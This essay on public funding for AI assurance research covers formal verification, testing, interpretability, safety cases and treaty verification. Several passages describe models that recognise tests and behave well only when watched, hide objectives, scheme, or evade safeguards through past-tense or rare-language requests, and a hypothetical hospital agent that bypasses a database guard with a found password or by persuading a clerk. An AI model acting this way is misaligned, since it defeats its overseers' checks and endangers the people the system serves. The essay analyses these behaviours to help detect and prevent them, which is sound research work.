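# Public funding of academic research on AI risk, and how to build a field that can verify the safety of advanced AI

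## What it means to assure an AI system, and why public money is sought for it

Assuring an AI system means producing evidence, strong enough to act on, that the system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Regulators of aircraft and medicines have worked out over decades what such evidence looks like in their fields, but nobody has yet done so for AI. There are few researchers who might, and many of them work for the companies whose systems need checking. Since 2023 the governments of the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada have begun to pay universities and public institutes to enlarge the field. How to design such a programme depends on what assurance requires and on why the companies are unlikely to pay for it themselves.

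### The basic terms, in one hospital

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a model that can use software tools to carry out tasks as well as answer questions, to maintain its patient database. The agent merges duplicate files, corrects addresses and sorts scans. Its most important rule is that it must never delete a patient's record.

That rule is a first attempt at a *specification*, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, but it isn't precise enough. An agent could destroy information without issuing a delete command by overwriting every field with blanks, or by merging the files of two different John Smiths. A better rule would be that staff can still retrieve today every version of every record that they could retrieve yesterday. Formally, if V(t) is the set of record versions that staff can retrieve at time t, then V(t) ⊆ V(t+1) must hold for every t, whatever anyone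 asks the agent to do. Even this rule fails once a law requires the hospital to erase some records on request.

*Verification* means checking that a system meets a stated requirement, by proof, analysis or test. *Formal verification* uses mathematical proof to show that a system, or a model of it, meets a precisely written requirement. An engineer could place a small program between the agent and the database that rejects any command that would shrink V, and then prove that the program works for every possible command. That proof would be valuable, but it would not cover an agent that bypasses the program with an administrator's password found in an old email, or one that persuades a clerk to run the deletion.

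*Evaluation* means testing a model on chosen tasks to measure what it can do or tends to do. Suppose the hospital runs 1,000 simulated clean-ups and sees no deletions. If the true chance of a deletion per task is p, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is (1 − p)^1000, which drops below 5% only once p exceeds about 0.003. The clean result is therefore still compatible with three deletions per thousand tasks, and at that rate a hospital that runs 500 tasks a day could lose one or two records daily. This calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment.

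This is one reason for *interpretability*, research that explains a model's behaviour, often from its internal workings. If such research showed that the agent spares records only when it detects a test, the 1,000 clean runs would provide very little assurance. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. An aligned agent would leave the two John Smiths alone even if the specification had a gap. Alignment differs from assurance because an agent may be perfectly aligned even if nobody can show it.

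All of this is harder for a trained neural network than for ordinary software. In ordinary software, a programmer wrote the line that deletes a record, and an auditor can find it. A neural network consists of billions of numbers that an automatic process adjusted until the outputs scored well. Nobody wrote its rules, so an auditor has no written rule about patient records to read. Testers also cannot try every input, because an agent accepts any text in any language. Bengio and colleagues describe safeguards that failed when a user put a harmful request into the past tense or wrote in a language uncommon in the training data. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists cannot yet offer robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

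### The case for public money

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone. Knowledge about safety comes close. If a university team published a reliable way to put an upper limit on the chance that an AI agent destroys records, every hospital and developer could use it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) tests how far the idea applies to AI, using climate change, nuclear safety and global health as comparisons. It matters to funders that a result becomes a public good only when someone publishes it, and companies can have legitimate reasons not to. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists several, including commercial competition, national security and the risk that attackers would study the defence.

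Exploratory research needs most of its money upfront, and much of the benefit goes to people who didn't fund it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the market therefore probably supplies too little exploratory safety research, and that public grants "remain essential". Grants are the usual remedy for this kind of market failure, but the paper also proposes another. A government could require AI firms to insure themselves through a mutual, a company owned by its policyholders, and so push them into a joint venture on safety research.

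How little of the benefit from safety spending a developer captures depends on how it gets paid. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) builds a mathematical model of one company that provides an AI model and several competing firms that use it. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The money is already spent when they bargain, and the provider recovers only part of what the spending was worth. As an invented example, suppose extra safety training would cost £7m and save the firms £10m in accidents, but the provider could recover only £5m of that through higher fees. The provider would turn down the training, even though it would leave the industry as a whole £3m better off.

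This supports the case less than it may seem to, because Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and the provider in the model buys more safety-training data, not new science. The downstream firms also generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because they compete with one another. There is better evidence on research itself. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) followed 800,000 corporate publications from 1980 to 2015 and found that firms do more research when they use it in their own inventions and less when rivals use it. A general method of assurance would be highly useful to rivals, so firms have less reason to develop one. Many of the people whom an AI failure would hurt are also not customers, so the developer does not bear their losses.

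Companies may have little reason to fund safety research that doesn't lead to a product. Delaney and colleagues sorted by subject the 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback, a technique that also makes chatbots more helpful, and 24% were about interpretability. Another 3% were about "safety by design", which includes formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways, and none were about the safety of many AI systems interacting. They then asked what the companies stood to gain from each subject in reputation, regulatory compliance or usefulness. They identified three subjects that might progress slowly without outside money: safety by design, the safety of interacting AI systems, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately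 train to deceive or misbehave so they can test safety techniques on them.

The remaining argument for public funding is that developers control much of the evidence about their own systems. They know what data they trained on, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues report that much of this stays undisclosed. Outsiders cannot easily redo the work, because the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 at that rate. Companies also hold internal systems stronger than anything they sell. Policymakers therefore face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for proof, they may leave the public exposed.

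*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) adds the records of systems already in use. Only the developer sees the logs of what users asked and the reports of what failed, and companies that partner with academics often keep the right to approve publication. The paper contrasts this with medicines, cars and aviation, which have independent testing regimes and compulsory disclosure. A bigger safety budget at the developer does not help here, because a hospital deciding whether to trust the agent needs someone other than the seller to have checked it.

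### The case against

Critics of public funding can point out that the companies have the models. Industry produced 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, according to figures in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and universities cannot get comparable data or computing power. The companies also do much of the safety research that other researchers build on. Strauss and colleagues compared five companies with six leading American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. The universities published more papers on safety and reliability (795 against 383), but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew far more citations for such work than any one of the universities. Citations partly reflect fame, since a paper about a model that millions use will attract readers whatever its merits, but fame is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

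Sharing results can also benefit developers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), in which AI scientists from several countries set out common research aims, points to areas of mutual interest where developers would want to share results widely out of self-interest. In those areas, the public-good argument for government funding is much weaker.

Another worry is that public money merely replaces private money. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, a survey of 35 years of statistical studies, found the results "ambivalent". More recently, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The intellectual spoils of war?*, found that when government-financed research in an industry or firm rises by 10%, privately funded research there rises by 5% to 6%. Much of their evidence comes from defence research.

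*The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) is a closer but less comforting parallel for university grants. It finds that people with university training add to innovation in firms, while university inventions replace corporate ones and reduce the demand for in-house research. Firms respond little or not at all to abstract knowledge on its own. The paper is not about AI safety, but if the pattern holds there, this last finding should trouble funders more than the replacement of corporate tools by university ones, since the public can at least see how a university tool works. A theorem about agents does not protect hospital records if no developer uses it.

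Supporters of public funding expect companies, however rich they become, to continue to do little research that neither improves their products nor protects their reputations. Opponents expect developers to take up a neglected subject as soon as it affects their business. They think grants will mostly pay for small-model research that developers ignore, or for work that would have happened anyway.

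The evidence so far is awkward for both sides. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to gain much more reason to work on model organisms, but Anthropic has since published a series of such studies, which supports the critics. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes issues in actual use, such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial settings, as supporters of public money would expect. But the universities' figure was only 6%. Academics who were free to study what the companies neglected mostly didn't, so a funder who wants those subjects covered will probably have to request them specifically. The critics have least to say about independence. Their best reply is that an outsider without access to the models cannot produce much evidence either, which is true, and a grant to the researcher does not provide that access.

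### Who has paid so far

Private donors funded this research first. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity then run entirely by volunteers, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk then gave it $10 million for research, and nearly 300 teams applied to its first call. Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that FLI chose 37 of them to share about $7 million. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon University would work on AI systems that explain their decisions. Tom Dietterich, then president of the main American AI association, would study how a system can notice that it is in a situation its designers did not foresee. Three projects tried to infer what people want by watching what they do.

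Of that sum, $1,186,000 came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which regarded the call as the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on the subject. It thought some of the projects would have found money elsewhere. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the small sums had helped deter some strong applicants from leading institutions. It also noted that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, was under-represented among the winners.

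The AI safety field was tiny in the mid-2010s. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put spending at $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at two organisations, and $6.56 million in 2016, with most of the money for academic technical research coming through FLI. These figures leave out verification work that mainstream computer scientists did for other reasons, so they understate what was already known about assurance. Several key researchers had by then left universities and non-profits for Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

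Private giving has since grown substantially. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization's commitments to AI safety are on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Gifts on that scale weaken one argument for public money. If the market underfunds safety research, someone outside the market has to pay for it, but that could be private donors rather than taxpayers.

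Governments began funding AI safety work in 2023, partly with philanthropic money. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million to the US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which used it to fund research on guaranteeing the safety of machine-learning systems. In the same year Britain set up the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial, and now has over 100 technical staff. In October 2026, after security incidents during the testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models, the British government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

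The amounts below pay for different things. AISI employs its own scientists and also makes grants. Safeguarded AI funds work towards a fixed technical goal, while the American programme and the Alignment Project invite researchers to propose their own projects.

| Programme | Country | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | United Kingdom | 2023 | £100m at the start; a further £120m announced in October 2026 |
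| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (National Science Foundation) | United States | 2023 | $20m, including $5m from Open Philanthropy |
| Safeguarded AI (Advanced Research and Invention Agency) | United Kingdom | 2024 | £59m |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Canada | 2024 | C$50m over five years |
| Alignment Project (led by AISI) | United Kingdom, with foreign and private partners | 2025 | £15m at launch |

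## Choosing which kinds of assurance research to fund

Funders of assurance research have to choose among approaches such as formal proof, testing and interpretability. Formal proof gives the strongest evidence, but so far it covers only small parts of an AI system. Testing covers the whole system but reveals little about rare failures, and even less about models that behave differently when tested. Interpretability might help with such models, but nobody can say when.

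### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers who verify neural networks mostly try to prove *local robustness*, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the answer. Suppose the hospital sorts its scans with a network that gives every possible label k a score f_k(x) and picks the label with the highest score. It labels scan x₀ as a chest X-ray, label c. The network is robust around x₀ within a radius ε if

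f_c(x) > f_k(x) for every other label k, and for every x with |x_i − x₀_i| ≤ ε at each pixel i.

This means that altering the scan cannot change its label as long as no pixel changes by more than ε. There are too many possible altered scans to test one by one, so a tool has to analyze them all at once.

A two-neuron network is enough to show how. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes a = max(0, x₁ + x₂), the other computes b = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the score is s = a + b. The label changes if s reaches 2.5.

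*Bound propagation* carries limits on the inputs forward through the network. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so a and b are each at most 2 and s is at most 4. That limit is too loose because a and b can't both be 2 at once: a reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and b only when x₂ = −1. Better tools replace the constant upper bound with a linear one. Over this range max(0, z) never exceeds z/2 + 1, and adding the bounds for a and b gives s ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3, which is closer but still above 2.5.

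*Branch and bound* then splits the problem at the point where a neuron switches on. If a is off, s equals b, which is at most 2. If a is on, the sloping line for b still allows s to reach 3, so the tool splits on b as well. With both neurons on, s = 2x₁ ≤ 2. With only a on, s = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. These cases cover every input and s stays below 2.5 in all of them, so the property holds. Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons that the bounds don't show to be always on or always off could need up to 2^300 cases. The tools work in practice because good bounds determine the state of most neurons without a split.

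In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early tool of this kind, and tried it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that the original proofs took from seconds to days and that some runs never finished. Their annual contest now gives each tool 116 seconds per property on the same networks.

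The networks also grew. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports successes with up to a million neurons. A year later the contest added VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. That is about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network has. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) reports that one tool, α,β-CROWN, proved ten of the first eleven VGG-16 properties in under three minutes each and found a counterexample to the other. VGG-16 was still the contest's largest network by parameter count in 2026. Parameter counts also make the tools look more capable than they are, because some VGG-16 properties let only one pixel change.

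Language models use a different design, the transformer, whose internal operations are harder to bound. The 2026 contest included two transformer image classifiers, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, which label only about 60% of small test pictures correctly. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many.

One set of problems in the contest does involve language. Its designers took questions put to a medical chatbot and questions asking whether a chatbot is human, then used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. They drew the smallest box that held all their paraphrases of a sentence and asked the tools to prove that a second, small network gives everything in the box the same label. The proof covers the small network, which has about 4,000 parameters, but not the language model or any paraphrase that falls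 outside the box.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this has drawbacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, one such network labelled 83.5% of pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% were labelled correctly and would stay so under brightness changes of up to 2/255. A wider version labelled more pictures correctly (85.4%), but the proofs covered only 60.3%, and 14% of the attempts ran out of time after 1,000 seconds. For changes of up to 8/255, the proofs covered about 35%.

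The verifiers also produce errors. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN, which won again, gave one such answer. Ladner and colleagues want every tool to eventually produce a proof that someone else can check. A shared proof checker would be a good project for a public grant, because all the teams need one and none has much reason to build it for the others.

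The US Air Force's research office, the National Science Foundation, DARPA (the American defence research agency) and the German Research Foundation have all supported this work. More money would probably produce usable guarantees for vision systems, aircraft and power networks. It is unlikely to do so for frontier language models within the life of an ordinary grant, partly because the models are so large. Another reason is that nobody knows how to define the range of inputs to check around a request like "tidy up the patient files", or how to describe every answer that would break the rules.

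### Proofs about software

Proof has advanced much faster for ordinary software than for models. Ordinary software includes most of the code around a model, such as the small program that guards the hospital's database, and the large and growing amount of code that AI models write.

For years, labour was the main obstacle to formal verification. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and required 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. DARPA could afford to put seL4 in unmanned aircraft, through a programme called HACMS, but few others could justify the expense.

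In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, had the AI model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Claude started from *fuzz tests*, programs that feed a library huge numbers of inputs to try to make it crash. It turned each test into a mathematical statement that no permitted input causes a crash, then wrote a proof, which a separate program, Rocq, checked. Where a bug made the statement false, Claude repaired the code and proved the repaired version. Ordinary tests had missed one bug, in an image decoder, for years. It appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, according to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, from the Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина.

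The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 1.5 million lines per library, and no person will ever read them. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that nobody needs to, because the proof checker is a small, verified program that rejects any invalid proof, and a model that writes one just has to try again.

Comparing the two projects on labour alone would be unfair because they prove different things. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification requires, while Claude's proofs show that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library that calculates drug doses could meet the second standard and still calculate the wrong dose. Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of Linux (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details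 Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code comes closer to the seL4 standard. Its team proved that the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal matches a specification of what the code should do. *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* (Tom's Hardware) reports that AI agents wrote 5.3 million lines connecting the machine instructions to that specification and flagged 1% of the code for human review.

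Someone still has to decide what to prove. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program. Cryptographers had a precise protocol to start from, and it takes no expert to specify that a program should not crash, but hospitals have no agreed mathematical statement of what an AI agent may do to a patient's record.

Public funders ought to favour specifications and models of computer systems over proof automation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several start-ups are already paying to automate proofs, so a university grant for the same purpose would add little. A hospital, a bank or a court could reuse a good specification for years, but whoever writes it has no obvious way to charge for it. The same is true of mathematical models of processors and operating systems, on which every proof about compiled code depends.

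### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a way to extend this kind of proof from a program to everything an AI system does in the world. The approach needs three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

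The world model need not claim certainty. It can be a set W of possible worlds, and the verifier can try to show that in every one of them the chance of breaking the specification is at most δ. But the public cares about actual harm. Let η be the chance that the real world is not in W, and let γ be the chance of a harm that breaks no written rule. Then

chance of harm ≤ δ + η + γ.

A proof can make δ as small as one in a billion, but this is worth very little if η is one in a hundred.

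Critics, among them Andrew Dickson in a 2024 essay, think that η and γ will stay large wherever it matters. A proof is about symbols, and nobody has a model of a human body or a city accurate enough for proofs about the model to hold for the real thing. Defining "harm" formally is at least as hard. The 2026 verification contest illustrates the modeling difficulty. One of its problems is to determine whether a network keeps a small drone stable, but the drone is itself a neural network that researchers trained to imitate a drone's motion. A proof would therefore hold for the imitation, but not necessarily for a real drone.

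Supporters reply that W can include worlds with stronger winds and slower motors than anyone expects, and that a monitor can hand control to a simple backup whenever events fall outside the set. They would also start with systems that already have good models. In another problem from the same contest, neural networks plan the output of power stations, and the tools check the plans against equations for power flow, line capacity and voltage that engineers have relied on for generations.

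The reply is convincing for power grids. It is much weaker for the hospital's agent, which can reach the database by persuading a clerk, because no one has equations that predict how a clerk will behave. So the dispute is about how much of the useful work of advanced AI people can confine to settings they already know how to model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency built its Safeguarded AI programme around this approach and has since changed the programme's direction. For other funders, work on single domains with established models looks like a much better use of money than work on a general solution.

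### Testing

Testing needs no model of the world, and its limits are easy to calculate. The calculation for the hospital's 1,000 clean runs works for any number of trials: if each fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

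For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A tester who wants to show that failures are rarer than one in a million therefore needs about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 4.7 million trials.

Running that many tasks is sometimes feasible. If a simulated task costs £1 to run and a program can score it, three million cost £3m, which a developer can afford. A university would find this harder to afford, particularly because the tests must be repeated for each new version of the model. Testing at this scale is not feasible for tasks that need a doctor to judge the result.

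The rule breaks down if the model can recognise tests. Suppose that it recognises a share q of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails at rate p in the others, as it would on the ward. Each test now fails with probability (1 − q)p, and the limit becomes

p ≈ 3 / ((1 − q)n).

If the model recognises 99% of the tests, three million clean trials support a claim no stronger than one failure in 10,000, and if it recognises all of them, the trials support no claim. The tester usually does not know what share of the tests the model recognises.

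*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examines 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. Many of them call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or will not escape control, but accept tests and paperwork as that evidence. A model that hides an objective whenever it is tested leaves the same record as a model without one, so the record cannot distinguish them. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or proof that a model has some ability.

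The argument is strongest for a model that recognises every test. A model that recognises 90% of tests will still, in some of the rest, reveal the behaviour it is hiding, so testers gain a lot by making tests harder to recognise. This is a practical research programme for a university, which could build tests from real hospital work, with patients' consent and their names removed, and measure how often models can tell the tests from real work. An estimate of that rate would be more useful than another million conventional trials.

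### Interpretability and safety cases

Interpretability could in principle avoid the problem, because a researcher who can read a model's internal state does not have to rely on its good behaviour. The simplest tool is a *linear probe*. Researchers record the numbers inside a model while it gives honest and deceptive answers, then find a weighted sum of those numbers that separates the two kinds of answer. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

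A probe that catches at least 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags about 1% of honest ones would be very good for an audit but less good as a permanent alarm. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers contain 100 deceptions. The probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Researchers also train probes on known deceptions, and nobody can be sure that an unfamiliar one would look the same inside the model.

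More ambitious attempts to explain how a whole model works have run into difficulties. Networks store many concepts in overlapping sets of neurons, so a single neuron rarely has a single meaning. *Sparse autoencoders*, a popular method for separating these concepts, have done worse than linear probes on several practical tasks, and Google DeepMind has moved towards more pragmatic methods. Anthropic has had more encouraging results. In a blind contest that Seth and Sankarapu describe, teams with interpretability tools did much better at finding a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the data. Because the teams with tools also had the data, the contest cannot show how much of their advantage came from the tools.

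Some researchers are trying to combine interpretability with formal proof. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism in a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) with a short symbolic program, and proves how it behaves on 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this does not verify the unmodified GPT-2. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a finding about one input and tries to prove that it holds for a whole neighbourhood of similar inputs. The method was tested on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. Both are early steps. Few companies would pay for such work because it would not improve this year's product, which makes it a good candidate for university grants, provided the funder can tolerate failure.

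A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writers must state which test supports each claim, which lets outsiders challenge the argument, but the safety case itself produces no new evidence. Google DeepMind published one for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company argued that causing severe harm this way would require both awareness of its situation and stealth equal to that of the best humans, and that the model lacked at least one of these.

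*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found after spending about a day a week on the case for three months. The case never defined "severe harm". It did not explain whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also found counterexamples to the claim about stealth, in which someone with the right access made a change without hiding anything and the ordinary checks failed. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 an error in new trading software cost Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of trading.

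The review took about four person-months, less time than many grants fund for one doctoral student's first year. Few kinds of assurance research produce so much that a regulator could use for so little money. But the reviewers could do this work only because Google DeepMind chose to publish, and they had little contact with the company while they worked.

### Treaty verification

The phrase "AI verification" also refers to *treaty verification*, the science of checking that states keep an agreement about AI. Suppose two governments promise not to deploy powerful models widely until the models pass agreed tests. Each would want to know that the other had complied, but neither would hand over its models to prove its own compliance.

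Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. Inspectors must check that what a state declares about its large data centres is true and within the rules, and that it has no undeclared ones. The paper proposes six largely independent sources of evidence:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
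- sensors that measure, for example, electricity use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Sensors that measure a data centre's power consumption would let inspectors check it against the work the state has declared. If inspectors repeat samples of that work on a trusted computer and find that the declared work accounts for only 80% of the electricity, the state would have to explain the other 20%.

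Whistleblower programmes could start fairly soon. The chip and sensor methods are much less mature, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade them until researchers make substantial progress. That work needs chip designers, specialists in tamper-proof hardware and people who understand arms inspections, few of whom would apply for funding advertised for research on neural networks. The two fields overlap where inspectors rely on tests of dangerous abilities, because only evaluation research can establish that a test measures the danger, even if an inspector can prove that a model scored below the agreed limit.

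Very little money has gone into this subject. Baker and colleagues list research funding among the open challenges and suggest AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA as sources. Companies have no reason to fund the work, because demand for it would come from a treaty that does not exist. A funder could achieve a lot with a modest budget by paying one team to build a prototype device and another to try to defeat it. The budget should be separate because, under a general call for "AI verification", the hardware proposals would probably go to reviewers who lack hardware expertise.

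### One route or a portfolio

Funders could reasonably choose one of these sciences and fund it properly. Neural network verification advanced partly because dozens of researchers worked on the same problems, in the same file formats, and met every year to compare results. Funding spread thinly across subjects rarely produces that kind of shared effort. A £15m programme, the size of Britain's Alignment Project at its launch, would give each of six subjects £2.5m if it divided the money equally.

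*The Singapore Consensus* takes the other side. More than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed it at a conference in April 2025. It divides technical safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and control, which means monitoring systems after release and intervening when they go wrong. Its underlying principle is *defence in depth*, the use of several protections in case one fails. Control belongs in any research portfolio, because a monitor that catches a mass deletion after ten records protects the rest even if every earlier method failed. But the list has a weakness as a guide to spending, because it was written to identify points of broad agreement among researchers from many fields, and such a document tends to include everyone's subject.

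Defence in depth also depends on the protections failing for different reasons. If pre-release tests miss one dangerous model in ten and a monitor independently misses one in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both. But if both rely on the model's visible behaviour and the same concealment defeats them, as many as one in ten could get past both. Funding five kinds of behavioural test therefore buys much less protection than funding five methods that fail for different reasons.

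Most public funders should spread their money across a few kinds of research, because nobody can yet tell which will work for frontier models. Tests that models cannot recognise as tests, outside review of safety cases, and specifications for particular industries could all produce something useful within a few years. Proofs about the internals of language models are less likely to do so that soon, and should get a smaller share of the funding. That share should rise sharply if someone proves a useful property of an unmodified language model, even one as old as GPT-2.

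## Setting the size and pace of the budget

There are not many people to do all this research. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a count posted on the online forum LessWrong, found the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 the same analyst had counted 300 and 100.

These numbers are rough. The analyst listed 67 active technical organisations and made an educated guess for each from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. Readers found that one organisation was listed twice and that Google DeepMind's safety team was probably larger than the 30 people listed. Another reader noticed that revisions kept raising the figures for past years, and suggested that the true total might be one and a half to two times the count. Like the early spending figures, the count also leaves out many academics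 whose relevant work goes by another name.

The number of technical safety researchers has probably grown by a fifth to a quarter each year. The analyst's fitted curve gives 21%, but this understates growth because it uses each organisation's current staff count for all earlier years, which makes the early totals too high. Going from 300 to 600 in three years would mean 26% a year, but that may be too high because the newer list covers more organisations. One reader estimated that the number of capabilities researchers, who work on making AI more capable, is growing by 30% to 40% a year. If safety grows at 21% and capabilities at 35%, the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher will fall by about two-fifths in five years.

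Safety research also makes up only 1% to 3% of published AI papers, according to *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which *Science* published in 2024.

Public budgets have begun to grow, though most of the new money is for broader security work. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the British technology trade association techUK, reports more than £415m for AI security in the UK's October 2026 budget. Of this, £165m is for biosecurity, £120m for AISI, £70m for a centre that looks for software vulnerabilities and £60m for a "National Cyber Shield". AISI can pass some of its share to universities, but the breakdown has no separate line for university research on assurance. AISI's counterpart, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), has a far smaller budget.

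Developers work with much larger sums. OpenAI and Anthropic are giving the British biosecurity initiative up to £200m in model credits and access, which is more than AISI's new funding. The $1 billion training run expected by 2027 would cost about six times what AISI is getting.

But £120m is a lot compared with the number of people who could use it. If a university researcher costs £200,000 a year, including overheads and some computing, £120m would pay for all 600 technical workers in the count for a year. Many of them work for companies that pay much more, so universities could not hire them at that price. Still, a government that wants to spend several times as much will have to find researchers who do not yet work on the subject.

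### Two proposals for how much is enough

*Managing extreme AI risks* says major technology companies and public funders should spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It argues that some technical problems may require breakthroughs, and that nobody knows whether researchers can solve them in time. Without that progress, a careful developer has to choose between releasing an unsafe system and falling behind less careful competitors. The paper also calls for research that helps when safety measures fail, such as work on detecting AI-enabled cyberattacks and influence operations.

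None of this explains why the share should be a third rather than a tenth or a half. The paper does not estimate what the research would cost, and justifies the figure by the stakes and by comparison with spending on capabilities. A fixed share has the advantage that safety funding grows with the risk, if capability spending is a fair measure of risk. Outsiders can also check whether a company meets it, but the result depends on how safety research is defined. A company could get much closer to a third by counting all its work on human feedback as safety.

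For a public funder, the rule produces more manageable sums, but they are still hard to spend well. A research council that spends £150m a year on AI would have to set aside £50m, enough for 250 researchers at £200,000 each. That one council would be funding the equivalent of over 40% of the technical workers in the worldwide count. It could meet the target more easily by buying computing power, or by counting work on ethics and cybersecurity, which the paper's wording allows.

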